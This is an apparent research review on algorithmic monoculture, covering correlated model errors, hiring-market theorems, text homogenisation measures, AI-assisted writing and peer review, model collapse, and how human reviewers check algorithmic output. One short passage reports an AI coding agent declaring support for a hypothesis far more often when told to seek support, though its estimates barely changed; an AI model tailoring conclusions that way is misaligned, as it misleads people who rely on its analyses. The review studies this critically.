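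The general proof works the same way. It starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's competitor uses this algorithm, the firm does better with its own evaluator, who may spot someone the algorithm missed. As the algorithm improves, the two options eventually become equally good for the firm. In the example, this happens when the algorithm is right about 77% of the time, and either choice gives the firm 4.86. That is less than the 5.2 it would get if both firms used panels, because a competitor with a better ranking leaves weaker candidates behind. If the algorithm improves slightly beyond this point, both firms will choose it and still be worse off than if both had used panels.

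The loss disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, an algorithm that is right more than 84% of the time finds Asha more often than two panels do.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also depends on two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions. In another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and a firm should use the best one available.

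The losses they calculated in particular cases were small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less when both used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They left open how large the loss could be under realistic assumptions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) addresses this question and concludes that the harm is limited. The theorem shows that a more accurate tool can make a whole group of users worse off, but not that this has happened in any real labour market.

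### Whether sharing data or models makes errors coincide

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components fail on the same people. In one set of experiments, they used American census records to train three models, which predicted whether a person had a job, how her income compared with the poverty line and whether she had health insurance. They counted a joint failure when all three predictions about a person were wrong. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on different people's records from the same survey.

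Across these and other datasets, sharing the records usually but not always raised the homogenisation ratio. Error rates in the reported examples were nearly identical in both versions, so the difference would not have been visible from accuracy figures alone. In the census experiments, the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An auditor who compared only racial groups could have missed people whom every model got wrong.

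Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects. The researchers built some image classifiers by adapting CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned internet images, and trained others from scratch on photographs of celebrities. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, buying from separate suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors when all of them train on the same narrow data.

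Those models were built for research and weren't used to make decisions about people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) came closer to real use by examining models already on the market. It found homogeneous outcomes in several settings, and improvements in individual models mostly did not reduce them. In a comparison with dermatologists, the doctors' errors partly predicted which cases the models got wrong, so some cases may have been hard for everyone. The models were tested on existing datasets, so the results can't show how many people lost a loan or a job because several institutions made the same mistake.

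### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two language models can agree often just because both are usually right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong. In one public dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

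Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more. But accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. An office that replaces one leading model with another may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

Random guessing is a low standard, though, because many questions have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the rest, and students who had never met might choose it too. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) analysed data from the same two sources and allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

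This doesn't settle the question, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. The excess agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies, whose answers showed that some of those questions were not difficult for every model.

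Whether to allow for the difficulty of cases depends on what the investigator wants to know. Suppose two fraud scores that share no data or components are applied to 1,000 honest claimants. Each score wrongly flags 5% of the 900 claimants with regular wages and 55% of the 100 with irregular wages. Within each group, the two scores err independently.

Each score wrongly flags 100 people, or 10% of the total, so if the errors were independent, about 10 people would have two false flags. The actual number would be about 32. A manager who wants to know whether the suppliers have copied each other should adjust for irregular wages, and she would then find no sign of copying. A tribunal that sees two flags and knows nothing about the claimant's wages should use the higher figure, because an honest claimant is more than three times as likely to have two flags as independence suggests, whether the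 cause is a shared component or a difficult case.

### Simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from the researchers' collection, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same ranking, 75% would have got none, so using different models greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected by every firm.

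The 0.3% figure is not a sensible target, because it assumes that firms ignore applicants' qualifications. Twenty good recruiters filling the same job ought to reject many of the same people. But real firms advertise different jobs, which would spread the interviews more widely.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten fairly small models, each from a different provider. Across 76 occupations, each model repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to call for an interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, but kept the applicant's qualifications the same. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the applicant less than half the time.

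They ran the test on each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Each model made 20 choices about each version of an applicant. If ten models had made every choice by coin toss, the share would have been about 0.2%.

Some of that rise is probably an improvement, because one of the two applicants will usually suit the job better, and ten perfect recruiters would all reject the other. The models gave more weight to relevant qualifications after post-training, and Bone and colleagues think this explains most of the rise.

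The age gap is harder to defend. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the equally qualified younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants. An older person could therefore apply to firms that use models from different companies and face the same disadvantage at most of them. But the experiment didn't use full CVs or real recruitment software, so the size of the gap may differ in practice.

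Shared preferences can overload one option even when choosing it is reasonable. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 language-model agents chose among 20 haulage companies. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one company, which couldn't carry everything. Using models from several vendors had no clearly detectable effect. As the popular company filled up and raised its prices, some demand moved elsewhere. Hiring simulations that leave out such reactions may overstate how long employers keep pursuing the same candidates.

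| Source | What the systems judged | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Hypothetical candidates | Mathematical proof and calculations |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Census and credit records, images and texts | Research models on existing datasets |
| *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* | Existing datasets | Deployed models, but no decisions about applicants |
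| Kim and colleagues | Exam questions and real CVs | Model tests and a simulated labour market |
| Bone and colleagues | Invented applicants | Simulated hiring choices |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Invented haulage companies | Simulated market |

None of these studies followed real applicants through several institutions that used the same system. That would require matching the institutions' records for each person, including the output each institution received and its final decision. A single employer or benefit office can't do this with only its own files.

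### Whether sharing excludes more people

The strongest moral concern about monoculture is that it could exclude someone everywhere for a bad reason. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem by itself. If one employer rejects an applicant because he dislikes the font on her CV, she can apply to another. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, one arbitrary judgment can exclude her from a wide range of opportunities.

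*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions a case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm was rejected for one job after another. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 hiring theorem) reply that with a fixed number of jobs, monoculture changes who is excluded but not how many people are. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill them all, ten people will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms do share one, rejection by the first firm doesn't guarantee rejection by the next, because once the first has hired its top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is at the top of every other firm's list.

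They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one each, in turn. If both firms use the same random ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own random ranking, there are 36 possible combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so her chance of exclusion is one in three either way.

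Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether sharing an algorithm is worse for a particular group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each one ranked some group at the very bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a whole group got no jobs, while a mixture might leave someone from every group with a job. If none were that biased, a shared algorithm could not exclude an entire group, but a mixture still could by bad luck. They add that auditors may find it easier to detect and correct bias in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

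Hedden and Raghavan's reply about numbers is convincing for jobs but much less so for benefits or loans. A benefit office doesn't have to refuse one claimant because it has accepted another. They accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work if the firms used different algorithms, but they set this case aside because it assumes extra jobs would appear. For benefits and many loans, though, a fixed threshold is normal. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of reliable borrowers, 20% of those borrowers get no loan when the lenders share a score, compared with 0.8% when their scores are independent.

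Independent scores also give more chances to people whom lenders should refuse. Suppose three lenders each turn away 90% of applicants who can't repay. If the lenders share a score, 10% of those applicants get a loan, but if their scores are independent, 27% get one from at least one lender (1 − 0.9³). Whether sharing does more harm than good therefore depends on how many applicants can repay and how many can't, and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

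Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Different algorithms can detect different strengths, as when the two panels found Asha more often than the better algorithm did. A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate, so employers never learn how well the others would have done. Hedden and Raghavan accept that variety is better on both counts if the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the alternatives. But they argue that one system combining all the alternatives could do at least as well, although they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

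### Testing a claim about AI forecasters

A high correlation between systems' errors doesn't always mean that they reason in similar ways, as a forecasting study shows. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the models work as "a single oracle with noise".

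Spiro puts the models' effective number at about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.2 for three such models and 1.3 only for an unlimited number.

A bigger problem is that both errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people draw their forecasts from a hat, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and half the questions turn out to be yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each person's forecasts have a variance of about 0.083. The outcome is the only thing their errors share, so the correlation is:

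0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

If two sets of random numbers were used as forecasts, their errors would therefore correlate almost as strongly as the three models' errors did. The models forecast much better than random numbers would, and their forecasts may well be closely related. But a correlation of 0.77 can't show how much of the overlap in their errors comes from shared reasoning and how much from events that surprised everyone.

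The effective number of 1.2 means that averaging the three models would remove only about 15% of the variance in their errors, but some of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the future that no adviser could have removed.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters. A fair comparison would calculate the human figure from individual forecasts on the same 568 questions. It would also help to calculate the models' correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and no, so that random forecasts would have a correlation of zero. Any remaining correlation among the models would still need an explanation, since some questions mislead nearly everyone.

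The same flaw affects Spiro's suggestion that the models inherited human biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd on Metaculus tended to overestimate the chance of a yes in the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. But if unusually few technology questions resolved yes, both the crowd and the models would seem too optimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other. Five subjects are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

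Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The study took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecasts from before that month with its first forecasts after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but both were also closer to the truth. After the study adjusted for this, a 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.23 percentage points towards the models. The 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.73, so the study did not detect errors spreading from the models to people.

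The test could easily have missed a real effect of that size, because its 23% power gave it less than a one-in-four chance of detecting one. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would give the usual 80% power, but the study's own standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

The timing also made an effect unlikely. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months when the later period began, and none of the three models in the study had been released. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three. A benefits officer who sees one score and has no record of her own accuracy is in a very different position.

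## Measuring whether information is becoming more alike

An institution's information can become more alike even when all of it is accurate. If three caseworkers use the same language model to summarise interviews, the summaries might all be accurate but leave out who looks after the claimant's children. Checking the summaries for errors would not reveal this omission.

People who worry about homogenised information often run together four claims that need different evidence:

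| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| One model repeats itself | Many answers from one model, compared with answers from many people to the same question |
| Different models resemble each other | One answer from each of several models, compared with one from each of several people |
| People who use a model write more alike | Texts by people whom chance assigned to write with or without it |
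| An institution's or field's information narrows | Everything it produces with and without the model, allowing for changes in subject, length and authors |

None of these claims implies another. A model may give everyone the same advice while its users ignore it. Letters to a benefit office may become more alike while the office learns more than before, because the model has helped people who could not have written one alone.

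### Turning similarity into a number

To compare thousands of texts, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated by a language model called an encoder. Texts about similar things tend to get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, x and y, is:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

To get x · y, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. |x| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. Identical embeddings score 1, and embeddings with nothing in common score 0. The usual measure of how alike a whole collection is, mean pairwise cosine similarity, averages this score over every pair. For n texts it is:

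H = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), adding up every pair with i < j

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for work and one for health. (Real ones have hundreds, and few have a clear meaning.) Three interview summaries might look like this:

- A, about a lost job: (1, 0)
- B, about a lost job and a bad back: (0.8, 0.6)
- C, about heart surgery: (0, 1)

The similarity is 0.8 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C, so the mean is 1.4/3, or 0.47. If a language model rewrites C and adds a paragraph about looking for work, C moves to (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity rises to 0.6 with A and 0.96 with B, and the mean of the three rises to 0.79. The summaries are more alike, but the score can't show whether the model padded C or included something the caseworker would have forgotten.

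A score of 0.79 also means little without a comparison. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with one encoder, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third.

### Why longer texts can look more alike

Liu had earlier reported that right-leaning users of the Reddit forum r/AskConservatives began to write more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The writing of left-leaning users of r/AskALiberal changed much less. That study used DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to judge sentence similarity.

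Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut each to different lengths. The average similarity, measured with DeBERTa, rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, although the authors and topics were the same. This increase was eight times the change Liu had reported among right-leaning users.

Those users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score fell along with their length and then levelled off. The original analysis assumed the earlier fall would continue, so the levelling-off looked like a rise.

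To find out how much of the result came from length alone, Liu and Shu ran a placebo test:

1. Pool the comments from every group and month, and sort them into narrow bands by word count, such as 40 to 56 words.
2. For each group and month, replace every comment with a random one from the same band.
3. Calculate the mean similarity of these substitutes for each group and month.
4. Run the original statistical analysis on the new figures.
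5. Repeat the process 50 times and compare the average result with the original one.

The substitutes matched the real comments in length but had random topics, dates and authors. They still produced a gap of 0.0072 between the two political groups, which was 81% of the 0.0089 gap in the real comments. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the gap was no longer statistically significant with any of three encoders.

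They found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, answers on two large technical sites grew longer and their similarity scores jumped, but the placebo scores jumped slightly more.

The 81% applies to one study and one encoder, and length affects other encoders differently. The average similarity of the shortened Reddit comments hardly changed with an encoder called mpnet. The risk is greatest when researchers compare texts from different periods, because people may start writing longer or shorter texts for many reasons. Liu and Shu looked at 12 such studies and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

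An office whose letters grew from 60 to 110 words after it bought a drafting tool should therefore run the placebo before concluding that its staff now write the same things. The tool may have caused the extra length, and readers may have good reason to dislike it, but it isn't evidence that the letters contain a narrower range of information.

### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models give similar answers. The researchers collected open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the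 same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers to different questions, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject, some vocabulary and a format. They used Jiang and colleagues' data to measure the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other might compare it to a thief.

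| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same question, same model | Above 0.8 | 61% |

The ranges in the middle row come from two ways of deciding which answers contained different ideas. Jiang and colleagues got the 61% in a test with a setting meant to make the answers more varied.

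One model's answers therefore pass 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. This is real repetition, but far less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested. The figures for different models are less convincing, because their range of 0.71 to 0.82 starts at about the level that answers with different ideas reach.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the paper's main example, in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. They quote Jiang and colleagues as reporting that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. In the data Schaeffer and colleagues obtained on 43 other models, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest contained many less common comparisons. So "two clusters" is a poor description, although 90% is striking agreement. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried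 12 topics on newer models, the answers about time were also among the least varied.

Jiang and colleagues make milder claims in another version of their paper, where they describe two "visually prominent regions" in a plot and call the unrelated pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale".

Neither team measured how varied people's answers to these questions would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly may only be copying them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the submissions, because they suspected that most came from language models. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the Artificial Hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved it.

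### Comparing models with people

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings and text length by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. 95% of the trees named were oaks. When he asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with older records of the first example people thought of. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. For instance, only 31% of people had named an oak as their first example of a tree. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. But the difference in method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the comparison is better evidence that different models resemble each other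 than the similarity scores are. However, it does no harm if every model names the same tree, and one-word answers can't show whether longer documents converge.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested longer texts. They took 195 New York Times debates, in which invited writers had answered a question such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. They then had five models write essays on the same questions. A main argument counted as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

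Two features of the study probably widen the gap. Newspaper editors have a reason to invite people who will disagree with each other, so these writers were likely more varied than a random group. The researchers also kept only one representative argument from each model's several attempts, which left out the less typical ones.

When the models were asked to be as varied as possible, between 45% and 82% of their arguments were unique, depending on the model. But each model still covered only about half of the arguments people had made, because much of the new variety came from arguments that none of the people had used. Together, the five models found 98% of the arguments made by several people, but only 68% of those made by just one person. The lower figure matters to a benefit office because a claim may depend on an unusual circumstance.

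Models may resemble each other partly because developers train them on similar text. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary writing, then fine-tune it on example answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), one model's answers were already very similar to each other after this fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences. The researchers then tried to teach a base model an odd metaphor by adding one example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still favoured comparing time to a river. Five to seven copies of an odd example could change its answer, while a single copy was enough to strengthen a comparison it already favoured. If other models behave similarly, buying a second one with different fine-tuning may not add much variety.

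### People writing with AI

A model's repetitive output doesn't necessarily make its users' work repetitive. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work starts from. Online participants wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

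Liu and Shu re-examined the 293 stories and put the published effect at 0.56 standard deviations for writers who saw one AI idea. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted story was more similar to the others in its group than about 71% of the unaided stories were to theirs. Liu and Shu also found the effect with three different encoders. However, the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the effect measured with DeBERTa to 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06).

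They also found that a popular correction can give the wrong answer. Some researchers subtract the average embedding of all the texts and rescale what is left, to try to remove what the texts have in common. On these stories, the correction made it look as though AI had increased variety. Anyone who uses it should check the result against an uncorrected comparison of texts of similar length.

The loss of variety may depend on how people get their ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a follow-up in which a model wrote 300 plots in the voices of ten different characters. Writers who used these plots produced stories about as varied as those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser's result is therefore good evidence that AI ideas can make stories more alike, but not that they always will.

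Essays written with a chatbot may lose a clear opinion as well as variety. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use a chatbot however they liked. About half of this group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without it. The other 27 relied on it heavily. They felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

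The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than among people without it. For example, if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. But participants decided how heavily to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let it write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway.

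Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. In the example, if the chatbot made no difference to light users, the increase across the whole group would be about 14 percentage points instead of 28. Neutral essays also don't show that anyone's opinion about money had changed.

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students' revisions were small and varied, while the models made larger changes that tended to move the essays in the same direction.

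Asking for light edits didn't solve the problem. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was not ready for them. A model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the reason, so the conclusion made little sense. No student saw these revisions, and some would surely have rejected that one. An officer with 70 files a day might not notice such a change in a summary.

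### Adoption and convergence in peer review

Counting how much text AI has written doesn't show whether texts have become more alike. Researchers have examined the content of AI-written text in only a few cases, one of which is peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated, even though the rules prohibited AI-generated reviews.

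Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human and another as entirely AI-generated. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, and they mentioned its clarity and relevance less often. The abstract describes the AI reviews' scores as "a full point higher" on average, but the detailed results give 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3.

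Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results, but differences between reviewers might. Those who broke the rules may have been less careful or less expert than those who didn't. The study also relied on another language model to identify what each review praised or criticised.

Reviewers can change what they emphasise without the range of their opinions narrowing. To test for narrowing, researchers could compare two AI reviews of one paper with two human reviews of another, and count the separate strengths and weaknesses each pair identifies. If every review lists five problems, two human reviews with one problem in common identify nine between them, while two AI reviews with four in common identify six.

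### Official writing and the range of science

The best-known figures for official and corporate writing measure AI adoption. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in complaints to an American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. They put the share at up to 24% for corporate press releases and nearly 14% for United Nations press releases. These estimates are based on changes in word frequencies across large collections, so they can't be used to identify which documents used AI.

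Those percentages don't show whether the regulator now learns less. A model could turn 1,000 different grievances into 1,000 polite letters in the same style, and the regulator might still learn everything it needs. But if the model leaves out the unusual details, the regulator loses information even when only 5% of people use it.

Studying topics would be more useful here than calculating a single similarity score. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked 29 models for solutions to climate change and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They could then estimate which topics became more or less common after fine-tuning. A benefit office could compare the topics in interview recordings and summaries in a similar way. If 30% of claimants mention caring for a relative but only 12% of summaries do, the office knows that the summaries are losing information about caring,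 and how much.

The largest study of a whole field's information, by Hao and colleagues, compared scientific papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't. Its 2024 version covered 67.9 million papers published since 1980, according to the research review *AI and jobs* (2025). Abdulhai and colleagues summarise the result as a three- to fivefold gain in individual researchers' output and citations, and a smaller collective range of topics. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao and colleagues covered 41.3 million papers and estimated that AI use shrank this range by about 4.6%.

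Most of those papers predate chatbots, and "AI" here includes older methods such as image classifiers. The study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when scientists write with language models. It also wasn't an experiment, and scientists in a few data-rich areas may have adopted AI methods first because those methods work best with plenty of data.

A narrower set of AI papers doesn't prove that science as a whole has lost anything, either. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year on 50 topics, and AI helps its scientists publish another 100 on the ten most popular topics. The new papers cover a narrower range, but scientists are still studying all 50 topics. If they had instead abandoned the other 40 topics to write the new papers, the narrowing would matter much more.

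AI doesn't always reduce the variety of research methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents each tested 20 separate times whether immigration reduces support for social policy. They had the same data as 73 human research teams in an earlier project. One agent, Codex, used methods about as varied as the human teams'. The other, Claude Code, tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

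The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their calculations. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90% of its attempts, up from 10%, while its estimates hardly changed. An institution that checks only whether its analysts use varied methods could miss this. However, the study covers one question and the agents could search the web, so they may do worse on a problem that people haven't already studied in dozens of ways.

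### Training on generated text

Language models could narrow information further if developers train new ones on text that older ones wrote. Suppose one letter in an archive of 100 mentions an unusual circumstance. A model learns exactly how common each circumstance is and writes 100 new letters. The chance that none of them mentions the unusual one is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If none does, the next model can't bring that circumstance back if it learns only from the new letters. After five rounds of training and writing, the chance that the circumstance has disappeared is about 73%.

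This happens even though the model has no bias towards common circumstances. If it is also biased towards them, as the models in Parikh's census were towards oaks, the rare ones will disappear sooner. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with language models in 2024, and rare material disappeared first. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse did not occur when each round added generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. In the example, keeping the first 100 letters would let every later model learn about the unusual circumstance.

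It is much less clear whether this narrowing has happened outside the laboratory. The web contains a growing amount of generated text, and developers also deliberately train models on such text. Parikh cites the March 2025 update of DeepSeek's V3 model (v3-0324), which the Chinese company trained partly on answers from another of its models. He describes this as one round of the process that researchers have studied in simulations.

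One round did not permanently limit the model to a narrow set of answers. Version v3.2, which was developed from v3-0324 through further training, gave some of the least conventional answers in the census, mostly because it chose more widely among the possibilities. Successive GPT and Gemini models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared only models of a similar class, he found no clear trend across the major developers. If training on generated text is narrowing commercial models, the effect is still too small to distinguish from the effects of their developers' other choices.

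## Designing review that can disagree and sources that stay independent

An officer with 400 fraud alerts to clear in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each one if she takes no breaks. Before choosing a screen layout or a training course, an office should compare that figure with the time a proper check takes. It can measure this by timing several officers as they check ordinary files without a target. The office should use the mean rather than the median, because a few complicated claims can take up much of a day.

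Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes on average. The officer can then finish 35 a day, and 400 alerts would take 80 hours, a day's work for between 11 and 12 officers. An office that can't hire them can raise the score at which the system sends an alert and keep paying everyone who scores below it. The office will miss some fraud this way, but an officer with 63 seconds per file would have missed some of it anyway. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved time in a similar way, by giving a second radiologist only the scans with the highest risk score.

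Reviewers need enough time to check properly, but time alone doesn't ensure that they do. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes for each fictional patient, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Whether reviewers check properly also depends on what they see, when they see it and what they have to do to disagree.

### Judging before seeing the output

Most public systems show officials their output before the officials make their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. It gives officials a rating with buttons to confirm or change it, so they never record an independent judgment. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove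 that officials defer too much, because the 3.2% covers every rating and many of the low ones may be right. Finding out whether they do would require a record of what officials thought before they saw the rating.

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI system was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Some participants saw its assessment before making their own, and others saw it afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw the assessments before judging.

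The design partly guarantees that result, because people who judged first hadn't yet seen the assessment that might mislead them. An office also needs to know whether those people would overrule the assessment once they saw it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less often than those who saw it first, but they still sometimes followed it.

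Judging first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people and makes them think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the steps that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such steps didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, still calls the evidence for judging first preliminary.

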